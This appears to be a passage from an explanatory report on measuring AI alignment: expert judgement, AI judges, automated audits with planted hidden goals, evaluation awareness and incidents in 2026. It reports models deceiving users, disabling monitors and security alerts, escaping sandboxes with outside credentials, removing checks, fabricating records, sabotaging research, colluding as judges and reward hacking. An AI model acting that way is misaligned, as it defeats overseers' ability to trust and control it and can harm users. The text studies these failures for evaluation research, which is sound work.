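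Mahmud and colleagues tried the method in five small simulated tasks. In the dog-walking task, the best possible average score was −2.00. Learning from ranked behaviour alone gave −4.19, and adding ranked gradient explanations improved this to −2.01. But saliency maps, which show how strongly a feature matters but not whether it counts for or against, lowered the score to −15.6, which was worse than using no explanations. The system had learned that dogs were important but not that it should stop for them.

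### Language models

These guarantees depend on a reward function that someone can read or query, a known list of features, and an agent that reliably pursues its goals. A language model in open-ended use meets none of these conditions.

Asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers is the most promising of the four kinds of access. But the value-action gap that Shen and colleagues found suggests that the answers sometimes won't reflect what the model would do. If each answer in a six-question test had a 15% chance of misrepresenting the model's conduct, a perfectly behaved model would fail about 62% of the time. Repeating questions would help only if the errors were random.

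Explanations raise a similar difficulty. Mahmud and colleagues' system calculates its gradient explanations from the reward function itself, but a language model's explanation is just more output. If the model writes that it stopped because of the dog, it might still have stopped for another reason.

That leaves watching what the model does. About 3,000 independent trials of one situation without a failure would give 95% confidence that the model fails there less than once in a thousand times. This is useful for a situation such as a request to delete a customer's records. But the result covers only that situation, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it.

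An evaluator could extend the recent audit by Bou and colleagues by fitting a person's choices between texts using the same features as the model's inferred reward. The evaluator could then calculate the probability that the model's reward weights satisfy each inequality implied by the person's choices, though the result would be only as good as the features.

The other approach, taken by *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), aims for breadth and does not use a reward function. It places 14 models in 394 simulated working environments, with 4,335 tasks in which values conflict, and judges the whole course of action rather than only the outcome. This is closer to real use than a questionnaire, but it gives no bound on regret. The benchmark also recorded only about one run per model per task, more than 60,000 in total, which is too few to tell whether a model's behaviour on a particular task is typical.

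Developers can still get some of the older guarantees by giving the language model a smaller job. In a travel product, the model could read the web pages and record how much time and money each option saves, while ordinary software applies the customer's weights and picks the option with the highest score. Anyone could then read the weights in the software and check that they match the customer's own. The model might still misread a timetable, but an evaluator can measure such errors by comparing the model's figures with the real ones.

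## What can expert judgement add?

Most requests to an assistant come without an answer key or a reward function that anyone could read, but evaluators can still consult experts. A hospital that wants a language model to answer patients, for example, could use experts in three ways. Doctors and ethicists could write the standard by listing what a good reply to a frightened patient should contain. Other clinicians could score the model's replies against that list. Researchers who study how AI systems fail could estimate the overall chance that the model is misaligned in some way that those replies don't reveal.

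Someone may be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. A philosopher who can explain what honesty requires may have no idea how often a model will lie.

### Writing the standard

*MoReBench* (2025) asked 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In about 59% of the dilemmas, the model advises someone, such as a person wondering whether to force down a friend's unappealing cooking. In the rest, the model acts on its own. In one of these, a model working as a research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

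For each dilemma, experts listed what good reasoning would include or avoid, not what the model should decide. They gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed every list. The lists contain 23,018 criteria in total, with at least 20 for each dilemma.

A response scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, and 0 if it does the opposite. Suppose a short list has weights of 3, 2, 1 and −2, and a response meets the criteria worth 3 and 1 and avoids the bad one:

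score = (3 + 1 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 75%

A blank page would score 25% on this list, just by avoiding the bad criterion. Across the whole benchmark, negative weights make up about a tenth of the total, so a blank page would score about 10%.

Because the criteria concern reasoning, two responses can reach opposite conclusions and both score well. To check this, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets had nearly the same average score (0.53 and 0.55). Thirty cases are too few to rule out a bias of several points, but a large bias seems unlikely.

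The criteria also show where models fall short. On average, the 14 models tested satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. The first figure may make the models look better than they are, since a model can avoid giving harmful advice by giving very little advice of any kind.

When two experts independently judged whether responses met the criteria, their Cohen's kappa was 0.75, which is high for a subject like this. But kappa measures only how consistently experts apply an existing list of criteria. Another philosopher might have written a different list, and the reviewers were unlikely to reveal such differences because they started from their colleague's draft. About 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A high score therefore means that a model reasons the way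 these philosophers would want.

### Combining estimates

When experts estimate something together in an ordinary meeting, the first number mentioned can bias later estimates towards it, and junior members may defer to senior ones. Structured expert judgement replaces the meeting with a fixed procedure for collecting, checking and combining estimates.

The best-known procedure is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert answers alone and anonymously. A coordinator then sends everyone the group's estimates and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers. This continues until the answers settle.

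Suppose three experts put the chance that a model has a hidden goal at 5%, 10% and 60%, and the third has seen the model switch off a safety monitor during a test. Feedback helps if the others read about the monitor and raise their estimates, but the group loses information if the third expert drops to 15% just to be closer to the rest. The coordinator should keep the first-round answers and ask for a reason with each revision, so that readers can tell which happened.

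Delphi usually gives everyone equal weight. Roger Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For each quantity an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The expert's weight is proportional to

calibration × information

An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that someone with perfectly judged ranges would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well overall just by giving very wide ones, such as 0 to 1,000.

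Say two experts are estimating how many of an assistant's next 1,000 hard conversations will go badly. A expects 60 and B expects 10. The organiser has also asked them the same question about ten earlier assistants, whose records are known:

| | Truth below range | In lower half | In upper half | Above range | Calibration | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |
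| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.0018 | 2 |

With equal weights, the pooled estimate is 35 bad conversations. Cooke's method gives expert A 99.5% of the weight, which raises the estimate to almost 60. Expert B gave narrower ranges, but the true value fell outside them six times out of ten, when it should have done so about once. Such overconfidence is common among experts in many fields, which is a good reason to test them before trusting their ranges.

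### The shortage of known answers

This example works because someone can count bad conversations, but nobody can count hidden goals that way. Suppose an expert says there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its developer's research, and a year passes with no known sabotage. The model may be harmless, it may have had no good opportunity, or it may have sabotaged research without anyone noticing. B's record on conversations might also be weak evidence of how well B judges sabotage.

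Weighting experts by their accuracy is even harder when they are judging the standard that AI behaviour is compared with. To score ethicists on whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, the organiser would already have to know the answer.

Researchers can check expert judgement against a known answer by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise, published by Anthropic in 2025, in which three of four human teams found the planted goal. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the trainers didn't intend. Four teams are too few for a precise success rate (the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 99%), and the same teams can't repeat the exercise now that they know the answer.

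Researchers can have AI auditors repeat the same auditing exercise as often as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an agent solved it in 13% of its runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. This supports the Delphi method's rule that people should start by working alone.

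Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set, with 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours. One model always flattered the user, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest.

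These rates help with the overall estimate. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit finds nothing. If such an audit would find a real one 58% of the time and never raises false alarms, the chance falls to

0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

If the audit would find it only 22% of the time, the chance falls only from 10% to 8%. The expert still has to supply the 10% and judge which planted models the real one most resembles, which Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows yet. They add that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge by themselves. The 58% is also too high for this purpose, because the auditor had ten guesses, and in a real audit nobody could say which was right.

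Anthropic's follow-up in January 2026 also included harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five versions of an internal Claude model. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but had not learned to conceal it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

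On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report and a set of average scores. The human found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This is good evidence that an expert can add to an automated audit, at least when the sabotage is blatant. It is weak evidence about the expert's calibration, because someone who is right 80% of the time would still get five out of five in about a third of such trials. Treutlein and colleagues also warn that a model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes or if it noticed the test.

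### When experts agree

Agreement between experts is more convincing when they could easily have made different mistakes. If the errors of n experts have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging their estimates reduces error about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.8 independent experts, and even a thousand would provide less than two. Experts who trained in the same departments and read the same papers could well have errors this correlated.

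Shared material can also produce shared errors. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their AI auditors summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool. Auditors that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those without them, and half used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. They identified excessive deference to users more often (in 41 of 64 runs, against 17) but the withholding of information to protect animals less often (37 of 64, against 60). Human experts given the same briefing might narrow their search similarly, so it makes sense to collect their first estimates before they receive it.

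Disagreement is informative when it shows what to investigate next. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and broadly agreed with Anthropic. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It recommended that Anthropic study the issue further.

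Two clinicians might agree on everything a model did but disagree about whether it should have told a patient's family the truth. More testing would not settle that disagreement. An average of their scores would match neither clinician's values, so the evaluator should report a separate score for each standard.

### AI judges in place of experts

Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use AI judges to score responses. *MoReBench* compared several judges with human experts on 7,176 verdicts about whether a response met a criterion. GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met"), at 77.5%, and cost $156. The researchers chose the open model GPT-oss-120b as their judge, which scored 76.3% and cost $1.91.

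Two experts with a kappa of 0.75 who pass about the same share of criteria would have a macro-F1 of about 87.5% against each other. The AI judge scores about 11 points lower. The true gap is probably smaller, because the benchmark reports each judge's worst result across three tested models and two types of dilemma.

Judges can also be swayed by things unrelated to quality, such as the order in which they see replies. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had five small models judge pairs of replies in both orders. Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever reply came second in 40% of pairs, and GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever came first in 42%. Having the judge comment on each reply before choosing reduced these rates to 26% and 24%. An evaluator who shows every pair in both orders can detect the remaining cases and count them as ties, but this doesn't remove other noise that judges add.

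A judge model's preference for its own work is harder to remove. The judge may favour a reply labelled as coming from its own company, and hiding the label prevents this. But it may also favour replies that resemble its own in tone, structure and mistakes. If the judge and the model being graded both have the same fact about a drug wrong, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct even when the label is hidden.

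This concern applies to Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored how well the newer model followed Anthropic's written principles. A version of Opus 4.7 also helped run the automated audits, alongside another Claude model, Mythos Preview. Models from one family have similar training and may reason in similar ways, so their agreement could reflect those similarities rather than good alignment in Opus 4.8.

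Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model, acknowledges that the scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases, but says a test for self-preference suggested this was not a large influence. That test checked whether the judge scored work more generously when it was labelled as Claude's, so it can't rule out errors that the two models share. Separate evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, address the concern better. They covered less ground than Anthropic's, but outsiders are more likely to notice what a whole family of models misses, provided they don't rely on the same judges. Favourable verdicts from related models should therefore count for less than the same number from unrelated judges, though this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 behaves badly.

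### Models judging one another

Using judges from many companies can reduce the dependence on a single model family. In EigenBench, models answer everyday questions from Reddit and judge one another's answers against a written standard, which Chang and colleagues call a constitution. The constitution for kindness has eight criteria, such as preferring a reply that shows real caring over one that only performs it. The models don't see the constitution when they answer, and the judges don't know which model wrote each answer.

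A variant of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties turns the verdicts into a table of trust. T_ij is the estimated probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of the whole group. Each model's final score is then

t_j = Σ over judges i of t_i × T_ij

with the scores adding up to 1. The scores appear on both sides because a judge's verdicts count for more when its own answers score well. Suppose there are only two models, and A prefers its own answers 60% of the time while B prefers its own 70% of the time. B's score solves

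t_B = 0.4 × t_A + 0.7 × t_B

which gives B 57%, against 55% if both judges had equal weight. If B became vainer and preferred its own answers 80% of the time, its score would rise to 67%, against 60% with equal weights. The weighting therefore magnifies self-preference in this example, though the effect should be smaller in a group of many models.

Chang and colleagues justify the weighting by assuming models that fit a standard better are also better at judging it. They concede that this probably depends on the standard. For example, a kind model may be a good judge of kindness, but a plain-spoken model may be no better than others at judging plain speech.

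The method can detect some real differences. A small Llama model scored 1426 on a standard for being loving. It scored 1579 when researchers prompted it to be loving and 1573 when they trained it to be. The right answer was known in advance here too, but this was an easy test because a loving tone is hard to miss.

Chang and colleagues also tried the method on 448 graduate-level science questions without giving the judges the answers. The resulting ranking of 15 models was only 12 swaps of neighbours away from the true ranking, and a random ranking would come that close about once in 200,000 tries. This experiment supports using the method for facts but not for values, although *Measuring AI Values* (Levine, 2026), a set of slides by one of the researchers, concludes that it "works for facts and values". Models that know some chemistry tend to agree on the right answer, while their errors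 scatter over three wrong ones, so popularity is a reasonable guide to truth. With values, models may agree because their developers trained them on similar data to please similar raters.

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Seven people, some of whom wrote the paper, judged the same models for kindness. The average distance between two people's scores was 0.3133, almost the same as between a person's and a model's (0.3130). But the first figure includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always 0. Without those zeros it rises to about 0.37, so people were closer to the models than to each other. This doesn't necessarily make the models excellent judges, because each person gave only about 400 verdicts. That made people's scores noisy, and two noisy sets of scores tend to lie further apart than a noisy set and a precise one. It would help to know how far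 people's scores were from those of a judge that gave every model the same score.

Levine also claims that the method resists coordinated gaming. In the experiment behind this claim, up to five colluding models put a secret word in their answers and had instructions to favour any answer that contained it. The three honest models kept roughly the same scores relative to one another, but the colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew. Chang and colleagues expect that colluders who followed their instructions more reliably would rank highest once they were a majority. Models with a shared blind spot could have a similar effect without a secret word, by preferring the same kind of wrong answer.

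Human experts can limit this damage. Chang and colleagues describe a way to reserve a fixed share of the weight for human judges. An evaluator could also have experts regrade a random sample of the AI judges' verdicts. The sample should include unanimous verdicts as well as split ones, because judges that all make the same mistake will agree with each other.

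## How do developers audit and monitor alignment?

A company that builds a language model can test it before anyone else uses it, and can later observe it in a large amount of real work. In December 2026, OpenAI described how it does both. It runs fixed tests, observes models during training and use, and has AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Each approach can estimate a different kind of rate.

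### Tests, observation and adversarial audits

When OpenAI finds a way a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tasks to test for that failure and runs later models on them too. Its tests of GPT-6.2 included whether an agent (a model that acts by using software tools) gets around an explicit refusal of permission, hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task, or obeys unauthorised requests from other agents.

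A fixed test can estimate how often a model fails in the situations it contains. It can't estimate how often the model fails in real use, because its designers pick situations that are likely to bring out the failure. Suppose an agent deletes other people's files in 5% of test cases where a full disk is blocking its work. If a full disk blocks one real task in 10,000, then

failures per task = 0.0001 × 0.05 = 5 in a million

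The test supplies the 5%, but the other figure has to come from records of real use.

During training, OpenAI tracks how often automated monitors flag misaligned behaviour, and it may change or pause a training run in response. It also monitors its staff's work with the models. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications. Developers would be unlikely to anticipate this misunderstanding when writing tests.

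Monitoring real work shows how often failures are detected, which may be much less often than they happen. Suppose a monitor flags 60 of 100,000 tasks and staff confirm that 40 of them were real failures. If the monitor catches 80% of failures, there were about 50 in all, and if it catches 20%, there were about 200. A company can estimate this percentage by planting failures and counting how many the monitor finds, although planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. When a safeguard blocks an agent's first bad step, nobody learns what the agent would have done next. OpenAI's researchers use models differently from most customers, so a rate measured in their work may not apply to other users.

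OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to look for failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary use or too serious to wait for. An auditor changes a task or its surroundings, watches how the model responds, and adjusts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

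The share of an auditor's attempts that succeed is a poor guide to how often the model fails in real use, because the auditor keeps adapting until something works. A successful attempt does show that a failure is possible. Researchers can then repeat that situation many times to measure how often the model fails in it, and OpenAI builds new fixed tests from discoveries that expose gaps in its existing ones. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because Sheshadri and colleagues' auditors often missed behaviours that researchers had planted.

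### Replaying real conversations

Developers can't fairly compare two models using records of ordinary use, because people give the models different work. OpenAI therefore takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has several models continue each one from the same point.

This is simple when the model only has to write a reply. But an agent may issue a command that the original agent never issued, so there is no recorded result to show it. OpenAI has a separate language model simulate the result, using a snapshot of the code the agent was working on and the tool calls and responses from the original session.

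OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a better comparison than one between two separate periods of use, but half as many flags means half as much misbehaviour only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's failures. Even if a type of failure had never occurred in 54,000 tasks, its true rate could be as high as one in 18,000, at 95% confidence.

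Developers can also estimate an absolute rate from real conversations, so that the weights D(x) in the formula for A come from actual use. OpenAI used the distribution of conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of the outputs of a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. The estimate is probably less precise than its four decimal places suggest, because a grader that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 acceptable outputs would produce a similar figure even if there were no violations. People may also use the new model for different things.

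Replay is also limited because the older model wrote the first part of each conversation. A replay that begins at the tenth step can't reveal a serious mistake the new model would have made at the second. Replay is therefore better at showing how a model continues work already under way than how it would have handled the whole task.

### How an automated audit works

Anthropic considers its most comprehensive alignment test to be an automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a similar open-source tool that any researcher can run.

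A researcher begins by writing a scenario in ordinary language. In one, a hospital administrator asks a model to review a difficult case. The patient's files include a memo saying that administrators monitor the cost of recommended treatments and will shut down systems that favour expensive ones. The model can switch off the monitoring by editing a file, and the researcher wants to know whether it will.

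A second model, the auditor, then simulates everything around the model under test. It writes the administrator's messages and invents the software tools and their results. If the tested model refuses a request, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach.

When the conversation ends, an AI judge reads the transcript. It first picks out relevant quotations, then uses them to write a summary and justify its scores. This order makes it less likely to invent details. Petri comes with 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation, and the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each. Researchers read the transcripts with the most interesting scores and often revise the scenario and run it again.

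In Petri's launch study, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best overall safety profile, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning. With the same scenarios, Petri can approximately reproduce the results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the two companies tested each other's models.

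These models are all old now, but the study is still useful for what it revealed about the method. Some models tried to report their simulated employer for things that the documents explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic thinks the models were partly responding to how the story was structured. If so, a high score for reporting wrongdoing could reflect a tendency to follow a dramatic plot more than a commitment to ethics. As a judge, GPT-5 tended to rate OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.75 to 0.85.

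### Why scores from different audits may not be comparable

Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A model's average depends on how many scenarios give it a chance to show the behaviour being measured, and that number is largely arbitrary.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 scenarios to the original 111. Suppose that 20 of the original scenarios tempt a model to deceive the user, that it does so 30% of the time, and that none of the new ones tempt it:

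before: 20 × 0.30 / 111 = 5.4%

after: 20 × 0.30 / 181 = 3.3%

The deception rate falls by well over a third even though the model is the same. Anthropic also rewrote many of the old scenarios and changed the auditors and judges, so results from the two versions can't form a single series. Comparisons within the new version are more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the strongest results in that version and rarely deceived users.

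The rewriting affected behaviour in a way Anthropic hadn't intended. Several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. This wasn't necessarily an improvement, because researchers who read the transcripts found that some models had probably missed the opportunity, which now appeared later and among more mundane material.

The audits in Anthropic's system cards have changed as well. The two models that helped to audit Opus 4.8 did not exist when Anthropic launched Petri. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. These additions are sensible, but they mean that scores from different cards aren't directly comparable. To compare two models properly, Anthropic has to test both on the same scenarios with the same auditor and judge.

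### The results of 2026

With that caution, audit results have mostly been favourable. *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi's review of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a model that took overeager or mistaken actions less often than any before it, though Anthropic also thought its failures could be the most dangerous so far. Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, released in June, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, so the results did not clearly improve with every release. *Claude Opus 5*, also by thezvi, reports that they were improving again by Opus 5. In September, Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model to date.

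A model can score well overall and still do poorly in some areas. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, although changes to the instructions it receives on claude.ai largely fixed this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests least often of the models compared in one set of agent tests. Those tests did not include the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production.

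The newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November and are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

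The fall from 39% to about 3% is far too large to be chance. The difference between the last two models amounts to about four scenarios if each model faced every scenario, so it is no reason to think Mythos 5.2 behaves better. All five rates come from a test that rewards escape, and they would presumably be much lower in ordinary work.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may notice that it is being evaluated, sometimes from ordinary clues. Researchers call this test recognition or evaluation awareness. Anthropic found Petri transcripts with messages dated 2024, so a model trained on more recent data could tell that they were not live. Petri's auditors also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, and asked nearly six times as many questions per message.

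Petri 2.0 is designed to remove clues that a scenario is a test. Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and requires a new version if the move looks implausible. Together, the two changes reduced test recognition by 47.3% in the median Claude model, but this figure counts only cases where the model wrote that it was being tested. Some clues can't be removed, because a scenario about whether a model will switch off its own monitoring must give it the means to do so, and that may be enough to reveal the test.

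Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic has also looked for recognition that a model doesn't voice, using tools that read its internal states. A judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readings connect test recognition to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the shares of transcripts that reached 6. They can be set beside the sandbox results for the same models:

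| Model | Left the sandbox | Recognition shaped a choice in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The table offers little evidence that newer models stay in the sandbox only because they recognise tests more often. The big fall in escapes came between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, when recognition hardly changed. But the two columns come from different tests, so recognition in the sandbox may have changed differently. The recognition figure for Opus 5 was 32%.

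cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. The complaint is fair, because the 43% says very little without one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts, and recognition shapes a choice in 43%. If recognition was all that stopped it from misbehaving in those transcripts, the rate without recognition would be as high as 44%. If the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real, the rate would be 0.

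Some evidence on the effect is less alarming than the upper figure. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, most models misbehaved about as often as before. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave auditors real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The average score for how hard the transcripts were to distinguish from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. The transcripts were still fairly easy to distinguish, however, so a model that behaved differently only when fully convinced that the use was real might not have shown it.

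OpenAI compared tests with actual use for models that often engage in metagaming, which means reasoning about how they will be graded or rewarded. Unexpectedly, these models respected warnings more often in actual use than in comparable test cases, so the test made them look worse than they were. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference partly depends on what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that thinks a warning is part of a puzzle may try to get past it, while one that thinks the examiner is checking its obedience will stop. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in actual use, which is reassuring for anyone who uses such tests to choose between models.

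This finding concerns warnings and does not establish that tests exaggerate other kinds of misbehaviour too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A more direct experiment would suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test in some runs but not others, then compare how the model behaves. It would need a control in which researchers disturbed the model equally in an unrelated way, since any interference might change its behaviour.

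### Scores and incidents

Incidents in 2026 offer another check on the scores. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations because of misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

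Anthropic's assessment the previous month had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5. The two findings are compatible, because an average can hide bad conduct in one kind of situation. Mythos 5 later scored 39% in the weakened sandbox, which suggests that a suitable test could have revealed the tendency, or at least that the model would often cross a boundary when a task required it. Anthropic's June audit was broad, but a reader who wanted to know whether Mythos 5 was safe to use in cybersecurity tests needed a narrower one.

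The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its own assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 cited uncertainty after the disclosures. The assessment stayed at "low" three weeks later, when Opus 5.5 achieved its record audit scores. That seems right to me, because the audits had also been favourable before the incidents.

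Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed in October. It describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. The company is trying to publish such reports more often, so a growing number of disclosures doesn't show that its models are getting worse. Determining whether they are would require knowing how many tasks the models had done and how closely they were monitored.

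OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. In other cases, a published test did give warning. For instance, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

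If a developer trains a model on cases similar to a past incident, a good score on a test modelled on that incident may show only that the model has learned to handle that kind of case. One such incident occurred in July, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which tests it had constructed after training, and how one of them related to the break-in. The revision adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

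A test can still justify a decision even if it doesn't accurately measure how often a model fails in real use. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model might have behaved better in production, as other models had with warnings, but OpenAI could not know that without releasing it. An unnecessary delay would probably do less harm than an agent that exceeded its authority in thousands of companies at once.

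### What improving scores suggest

Optimists can point to how quickly developers have reduced some failures once they knew about them. The sandbox results improved more than tenfold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, released five months apart. Anthropic also had AI agents propose remedies for ten alignment failures, and regards the results as early signs that part of this work could be automated. If developers can find a failure, measure it and train it away within months, alignment looks like a tractable engineering problem. Outsiders have also given the assessments some support. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but objected to its judgement on a separate risk.

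A sceptic could argue that scores improve because companies train against the failures they already test for. Failures a company hasn't thought of will be missing from both the training and the score. Anthropic itself calls tests like Petri only proxies for real-world misalignment, and it did not check whether the gains from its agents' remedies would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

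The fall in sandbox escapes is hard to dismiss as an artefact, and OpenAI's comparison suggests that better test results often carry over to production. It is therefore reasonable to believe that newer models behave better in the kinds of situation developers have studied. The case that they also behave better in unfamiliar situations is much weaker, because the long-running model and the agent that disabled security alerts both failed in ways that were discovered through use.

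Developers could test the optimistic reading by having a separate team write new scenarios from incidents that occurred after a model's training ended, and keeping those scenarios from the people who train its successors. Before each release, they could also publish how many failures of particular kinds they expect per million tasks, then compare the forecast with what monitors found. If models kept improving on scenarios nobody had trained them for, and the forecasts were roughly right, the sceptics would have much less to object to.

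## Whose values are the standard, and what if they change?

Developers' audits mostly test for behaviour that the developers regard as bad. Other people may judge the same behaviour differently. Suppose an assistant helps landlords write to tenants who are behind on the rent. Landlords find 95% of its letters acceptable, a sample of the public finds 80% acceptable and tenants find 60% acceptable, while 90% comply with the developer's published rules. The alignment estimate for the same letters could then range from 0.60 to 0.95, depending on whose standard is used.

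### Four possible standards

Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, argue that developers should look beyond generic helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They ask, among other things, which audience a model should be aligned with, from a mass audience down to a pair.

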